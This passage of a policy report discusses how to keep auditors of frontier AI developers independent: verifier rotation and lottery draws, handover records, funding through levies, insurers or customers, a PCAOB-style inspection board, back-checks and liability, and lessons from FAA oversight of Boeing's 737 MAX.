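Closeness also has value. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises research showing that examiners added information missing from public data, and that on-site work and proximity made this information more useful. The best arrangement for AI may be to keep a permanent office inside the developer but rotate its staff.

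Rotation does little about examiners who want to join the industry. One safeguard is to recheck the recent work of anyone who leaves for a company they supervised. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office found that the FDIC wasn't collecting information on where its departing examiners were going, which made it hard to decide whose work to review.

Banning moves into industry could make it harder to hire good people. PBS describes a study of more than 35,000 bank regulators' careers, which found that the chance to move into industry may help agencies attract better staff. Because AI verifiers have very few experts to hire from, rechecking the work of those who leave seems better than a long ban on such moves.

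### How long a lottery keeps the same auditor

If a regulator draws each developer's verifier afresh every term, it gets some rotation without a separate rule. With n equally likely verifiers, the current one has a 1/n chance of staying for another term. The chance of at least two terms in a row is 1/n, the chance of at least three is 1/n², and so on. The average unbroken run is therefore

1 + 1/n + 1/n² + … = n/(n − 1) terms

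| Eligible verifiers | Chance of a second term in a row | Average run | Chance of at least three terms in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 terms | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.5 terms | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.25 terms | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.11 terms | 1% |

With five verifiers, a lottery breaks up most relationships quickly. With two verifiers and three-year terms, the average run is six years, and a quarter of runs last at least nine. The verifier still has no financial reason to be lenient, because its report doesn't affect the next draw, but its staff have plenty of time to make friends and become attached to their past opinions.

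A bar on immediate return limits a verifier to one term at a time, but it also makes the draw more predictable. If each of n verifiers must sit out b terms after serving, only n − b are eligible for each draw. With two verifiers and a bar of one term, the two alternate. Each then inspects the other's work at every handover, and they may quietly agree to be lenient with each other. With three verifiers and a bar of two terms, the order is also fixed, so a developer knows years in advance which verifier is coming and can try to win its favour early.

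A ban on consecutive terms is harder to satisfy when every verifier is busy. If four verifiers each audit one of four developers, there are 24 ways to pair them, but only nine give every developer a different verifier from last time. Exclusions for conflicts of interest and poor security could easily rule out all nine. The regulator would then have to relax one of the rules, and letting a verifier stay for a second term is probably safer than letting one audit a developer it has a consulting contract with.

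### Terms for auditors of fast-changing systems

Accounting's term limits for auditors are far too long for frontier AI. A developer that started a nine-year Korean cycle at the end of 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, would only be finishing it now. It could have kept one auditor of its own choice for the first six years of the cycle, while its technology changed almost completely.

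Rapid change also weakens part of the case for long service. A verifier's knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within months. Knowledge of the company lasts longer: where it keeps its records, how its monitoring works, and which managers can delay a release. New people can learn much of this from their predecessors if their terms overlap.

The table compares four ways of arranging this, assuming that a new team needs three months to learn how a developer works.

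| Design | Longest stay | Who remembers last year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, no overlap | 1 year | Nobody | The team spends a quarter of its term learning |
| Three-year terms, with the new firm shadowing the old one for three months | 3 years, plus the shadowing | The old firm, until it leaves | Paying for two teams adds about 8 per cent to the cost |
| One firm, with a third of its team leaving every year | 3 years for each person; no limit for the firm | Two-thirds of the team | The firm still defends its old opinions |
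| Two firms with two-year terms, one of which changes every year | 2 years | One of the two firms | It takes two firms to cover each developer |

The fourth design looks best in principle, because someone always knows the company and someone is always new, but it would use up the pool of verifiers very quickly. With only two or three capable firms, a regulator would probably have to accept the third design, which resembles the EU's gradual rotation of senior staff. Under that design, two of the six members of METR's team at Anthropic could leave each year. Once there were about five firms, the second design with a bar on immediate return would still leave four candidates for each draw.

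A handover can leave it unclear who is responsible for old findings. The old verifier no longer has access, so it is unlikely to know when a finding stops being true. The rules could give the new verifier 60 days to adopt, qualify or withdraw each earlier finding. Until then, the old verifier should remain responsible for correcting anything it learns was wrong when it wrote the report.

The new verifier also needs good records. When a European company changes its audit firm, the old firm must give the new one access to its detailed reports from previous years and to whatever it told regulators, and must be able to prove that it did so. A file for AI verifiers should include more:

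- the full tests and results, with the exact version of each model and the tools it had
- every request for access that the developer refused or delayed
- corrections that the developer promised, with dates and evidence of whether it made them
- disagreements with the developer, including wording that changed after it saw a draft
- claims that the old verifier accepted without checking

The last item may be the most useful, because it shows a new team what nobody has examined. The old verifier should send the file through the regulator so that the developer can't edit it. A new verifier that reads its predecessor's conclusions on the first day may simply repeat them. It could start with the test results and records, and write down its own view of the main risks before reading the old conclusions.

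Developers may try to release a risky model in the first weeks of a new verifier's term, when it doesn't yet know what to ask. The old verifier should finish any assessment it has already begun, and its overlap with the new one should cover any major release planned for those weeks.

Unscheduled changes of auditor deserve more suspicion than planned ones. Gipper and colleagues found that when American audit partners left a client early for no clear reason, the client was more likely to have corrected its accounts in the year before, and inspectors had found more faults in the audits. Audit firms seem to have been removing partners whose work was poor. An AI developer, however, might remove a verifier for being too thorough, and the FRONTIER Act would let it do so without explaining why. European rules require regulators to pass on an adequate explanation whenever an auditor resigns or a company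 dismisses one. An AI regulator could demand such an explanation, hear the verifier's side in private, and tell the next verifier what it learned.

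## Other ways to pay and police auditors

Random assignment and rotation weaken a developer's influence over its verifier, but they don't settle who should pay the verifier. Instead of the developer, the payer could be a regulator using an industry levy, a government using tax money, an insurer, or the developer's large customers. Each wants an audit for different reasons, which affect what the auditor looks for.

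| Payer | Who would select the auditor | What the payer most wants to know | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | The regulator or fund that holds the money | Whether developers meet the legal standard | Developers lobby together over the levy and the fund's rules |
| Government budget | A public agency | Whether a model threatens the public or national security | Politicians can cut the budget, or protect a favoured industry |
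| Insurer | The insurer | How much it is likely to pay in claims | Harms that the policy excludes, or that are too big to pay for, get little attention |
| Large customers | The customer, or a group of them | Whether the product works and keeps their data safe | Harms to strangers get little attention |

### Levies, taxes and customers

Tech Policy Press has published a plan for a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. The sums are small for this industry. A levy of 0.05 per cent on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $50 million a year, which could pay for six audits at $5 million each and leave $20 million for checking the auditors.

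Each developer's share should depend on its size, not on how long its auditor works. Otherwise every extra day of testing would cost the developer money and give it a reason to complain about thorough auditors. The plan also has the fund take advice from industry, which makes sense for questions such as how to keep test results secure. But if developers could influence who got the next contract, they would collectively regain much of the power each had lost.

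Paying auditors with tax money removes their dependence on developers. But governments also buy AI systems and want their own country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals, so an agency might not welcome a finding that a leading domestic developer should delay a release. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of audit regimes by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), recommends a mix of public money and industry fees. This would at least make it harder for either the government or the industry to cut off the auditors' funding by itself.

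Customers already pay for some audits of their suppliers, and Short and colleagues found that factory inspectors recorded more violations when the brand paid than when the supplier did. A bank could likewise pay for an audit of a developer before signing a large contract. But the bank mainly wants to know whether the model will leak its clients' data, and gains little from learning that the model could help someone make a pathogen. If many customers wanted the same information, each would prefer that another paid for it.

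### The case for insurers as verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wants insurers to do the verification. In an essay for AI Frontiers, he argues that competition among developer-paid verifiers rewards leniency. He says licensing won't fix this, because a government able to check verifiers' technical judgements would hardly need to outsource the work.

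Under Weil's alternative, every frontier developer would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer's risks or hire specialists to do it. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it. It could also require safety fixes as a condition of continued cover. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

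Weil uses the history of product testing to support this. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could start fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt. Much of the risk from frontier AI, however, falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. A closer model for AI is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund and which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

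The proposal depends on courts holding developers liable, since an insurer won't pay for harm that its client doesn't have to compensate. Political support for such liability may be growing. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflicts over who will pay.

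### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can't lose more than the limit of its policy, so it has little reason to worry about damage above that limit. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $2 billion, and each year the developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion. The public's expected loss is $1.02 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $22 million. A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save the public $500 million a year on average and the insurer $1 million. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, the insurer wouldn't insist on it.

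Weil concedes most of this. He describes insurance as the right tool only for the "insurable layer" of reasonably likely harms, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private pool of capital could cover. His main reply is that many precautions against insurable harms also reduce the risk of larger ones. Better containment of AI agents, for example, should prevent both small and large break-ins. This is plausible for hacking and stolen models but less convincing for biological weapons, where small accidents may be too rare for insurers to care about the safeguards.

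Several arrangements could raise the amount at stake. American nuclear law makes every reactor operator contribute after an accident at any reactor. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar scheme, "shared residual liability", under which frontier developers would cover one another's unpaid damages. Six developers contributing up to $50 billion each could pay for $300 billion of damage, and each would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. Investors could also supply money through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. They would receive regular payments from the developer but could lose their investment if a specified disaster occurred.

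The government could cover losses above what the industry can pay. Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes a compulsory scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, in which the government would charge developers a fee that reflects their risk (Trout 2024). After an existential catastrophe, however, there might be no government left to pay.

Setting the fee would require someone in government to judge how risky each developer was. Weil's plan has a similar problem. It would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums leave out. Frontier audits exist mainly to control those risks, so the government would still need much of the expertise that insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

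### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers have few past AI disasters to learn from, but Weil replies that they have covered new risks before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors. An insurer can set a price it is willing to accept without knowing the exact probability of an accident. It can also charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess, which would give developers a financial reason to be open.

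Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box". If the law required developers to buy cover, they might not be able to find any.

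A high premium also improves safety only if the insurer can tell when a developer has become safer. If the insurer charges every developer $100 million because it can't tell good safeguards from bad ones, no developer can lower its premium by improving its safeguards. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* considers this lack of information the most basic problem for insurers that cover companies using AI. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security controls.

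An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification should come before insurance, because insurers have no trusted assessment of catastrophic risk to work from. That order seems more realistic. An insurer could then hire licensed verifiers and would have its own reasons to want accurate reports, at least about losses it might have to pay.

### Whether insurers should compete

Competition could push premiums too low. If three honest insurers put a developer's yearly chance of a major loss at 2, 5 and 8 per cent, the one that says 2 per cent will probably offer the cheapest policy and win the business. Weil expects such an insurer to learn from its losses, but that could take a long time. An insurer that charged half the correct premium for a risk of 1 per cent a year would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, and by then the managers who sold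 the policy might have collected their bonuses and left.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers reduced harm and others in which they didn't. Some insurers enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company takes less care when its insurer will pay for accidents. Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

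Weil relies on competing insurers to price the more likely harms, whereas Trout wants a single specialised insurer to cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout would also bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. One argument for a single insurer comes from a LawAI blog post about fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from the work than any one homeowner. An insurer of every frontier developer would likewise gain from safety research that all of them could use.

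The single insurer could be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) argues that a mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, because the developers' own money would be at risk. Each member would have good reason to object to a reckless rival. But all the members would prefer low premiums and convenient rules, and they would own the organisation that audits them. A mutual looks more useful as an addition to public oversight than as a replacement for it. Trout's employer would presumably benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

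### An auditor of auditors

Whoever pays, somebody has to check the auditors' work. American accountants mostly regulated themselves until 2002, when Congress created the PCAOB, the board that Brundage and colleagues take as their model for AI. It has four main functions:

- **Registration.** An accounting firm must register before it can audit a company listed in the United States.
- **Inspection.** The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.
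- **Standards.** It writes the rules for how firms carry out audits and control their quality.
- **Sanctions.** It can fine firms and individuals, or suspend or bar them from auditing listed companies.

The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's wider quality controls secret for a year and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but a company choosing an auditor during that year may not know about them. A similar rule could suit AI verifiers, since publishing their security weaknesses might help attackers.

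Some of the board's rules protect it from capture by accountants. Only two of its five members may be certified public accountants, and its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, not from the firms it inspects. But the SEC appoints the members and approves the board's rules and budget. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has also been able to dismiss members without showing good cause.

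### Whether inspections improve audits

The board's inspection results look encouraging at first. They show the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures below cover the four largest American firms. The 2025 figures come from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), and the rest come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

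| Inspection year | Audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, according to the PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG. Comparisons between firms are also unreliable. Inspectors found deficiencies in eight of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed and in three of the 64 Deloitte audits covered by the PCAOB (2026) report on Deloitte, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

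CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of the fall from 2024 to 2025 happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but notes that a change in inspection methods or in the regulator's attitude could explain it just as well as better auditing. The board has said strangely little about what the firms did to improve so quickly.

The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases about audits that year before she left and only five after. Over 98 per cent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties also came before she left. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, reports that the board's budget has been cut too.

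In June 2026, the board proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August, it was preparing to close its office for investors, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Both plans came too late to affect the 2025 inspections, but they show how quickly an oversight board can change direction when the politicians who oversee it change theirs.

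A board could test whether its standards had slipped by having current inspectors review some old files without seeing the original results. If they found far fewer deficiencies than the earlier inspectors had, the board would know that at least some of the improvement wasn't real.

Better evidence comes from countries that refused to let the board's inspectors in. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter.

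Reading an AI verifier's files is a limited check on its work. An inspector can see that the verifier never tested a safeguard, but it is much harder to tell whether a tester who reported finding nothing tried hard enough.

### Repeating part of the work

Back-checks by a second team, like those in Gujarat, deal with this better. The regulator has to decide whether to repeat a few whole audits or a few parts of every audit.

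Suppose each report contains 40 claims, a lenient verifier has softened four of them, and the regulator can afford to repeat a quarter of the work. If it repeats one audit in four, it has a 25 per cent chance of picking that report. If it repeats ten random claims from every audit, it has about a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one softened claim. In the leniency condition, where an honest adverse report cost the verifier $9 million in expected future profits, sampling claims instead of whole audits would reduce the penalty needed to deter leniency from $36 million to about $13 million.

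The advantage disappears if the verifier softened only one claim, because the chance of catching it is then 25 per cent either way. The regulator should therefore always repeat the one or two tests that matter most and choose the others at random. The regulator also won't always recognise a softened claim. If it recognised one only half the time, the 70 per cent chance would fall to about 42 per cent.

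AI models complicate repeat tests because they can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gave dangerous help in 20 of 100 attempts, a second tester using the same method might well count 14 or 27. A single difference therefore proves little, but honest errors should go in both directions about equally often. If a verifier's results were more favourable to the developer than the repeat tests in at least nine of ten cases, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that pattern only about 1 per cent of the time.

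The second team also needs the same model, filters and tools as the first, so developers would have to keep exact copies. The regulator could also plant a fault, for example by having a developer switch off one filter in a test copy, to check whether the verifier notices. Very few people at the developer could know, because warning the verifier would ruin the test.

Back-checks work less well for judgements, because if two panels disagreed, a regulator would still have to work out which was right.

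### Making auditors liable

The law could penalise lenient auditors by fining them, revoking their licences or letting victims sue them. Lawsuits would compensate people harmed by bad audits, and might make auditors turn away developers that hide records. Auditors would also want insurance against such claims, which would give insurers a reason to check how carefully they worked.

The main argument against liability is that the potential damages could far exceed the fee. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo made this point about accountants in 1931, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A verifier paid $3 million could face claims from every victim of a cyberattack, which might deter most applicants. Juries also judge an audit after the disaster, when the warning signs look more obvious than they did during the audit.

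Liability is also a weak deterrent when disasters are rare. If a lenient report has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the victims then have an even chance of winning in court, the verifier has only a 0.5 per cent chance of paying. To outweigh $9 million in future profits, the damages would have to exceed $1.8 billion, which is more than any small verifier could pay.

A better rule would penalise false or careless statements even if no one was harmed. A verifier that reported testing a safeguard it never tested would owe a penalty once a back-check showed this. Capping the penalty at ten times the fee would keep the risk manageable for honest firms. With a fee of $3 million, the maximum penalty would be $30 million, enough to deter leniency in the example if the chance of discovery were above 30 per cent. Liability for harm could then be limited to gross negligence and deliberate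 wrongdoing. The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause would block most lawsuits by victims, but Congress could still add such penalties.

### When the government should audit directly

In all of these arrangements, a private body does the audit. Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit regimes, eight American and one European, to see when public officials do the audits instead. The nine included those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

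Governments were more involved when the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive, and when the industry had only a few companies. With radio devices, which are numerous and relatively harmless, private bodies did most of the testing, and officials mainly checked the testers.

Stein and colleagues turn this into a series of decisions. The regulator first asks how critical a check is. If it is critical, independence matters most, and a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. Otherwise, the regulator can give more weight to who already has the staff, skills and access to do it cheaply. For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need inside access to a model and concern national security. Under public supervision, private auditors could check company governance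 and security and run standard tests of the finished model.

Stein and colleagues compared what governments do, and they say they didn't measure how effective the regimes were. Some of their measurements are also crude. For example, they judge the uncertainty of a risk partly by the length of the technical standards about it. But the recommended split makes sense, because a government can use secret knowledge about weapons to test a model but has no special advantage in checking whether a company held its safety meetings.

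They estimate that a large country would need hundreds of public staff for this. One of their methods scales up the staff of other regulators to match an AI industry worth $25 billion. By this method, a nuclear cybersecurity staff of 40 becomes an AI staff of 1,250 to 2,000. The industry has grown a great deal since then, and its revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. Estimating staff from the amount of work seems more useful. They think a single threat might need up to a dozen auditors, so testing six developers for four threats each would take up to 288 people, or fewer if teams covered several developers in turn.

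If the government audited developers directly, it would have difficulty hiring the experts it needed, because developers pay much more. Its audits would also need an outside check, since an agency that approved a dangerous model would have a reason to defend its decision.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues found that aviation is one of the regimes with the most government involvement. Yet the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who did this work there, and the FAA was supposed to supervise them.

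The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. It later made the software more powerful, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA engineers didn't know about the change.

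The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were in a worse position than an outside verifier, because Boeing controlled their careers and not just a contract.

Hadfield and Clark blame underfunded supervision, and money was part of the problem. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation hasn't always failed, since American flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. But on the 737 MAX, the FAA often didn't know what to ask about. A government AI institute that mostly read the results of developers' own tests would have the same weakness, even if it were legally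 the auditor.

A public auditor should therefore itself test whatever is new and dangerous, and take back delegated work when the design changes significantly. For instance, if a developer gave a model access to its own training systems, an earlier decision to let the developer's staff check the safeguards should lapse.

In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and banned managers from interfering with them. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternate weeks, which makes it easier to compare their work. If inspectors find far fewer faults in Boeing's weeks than in the FAA's, the FAA will have good reason to go back to issuing all the certificates itself.
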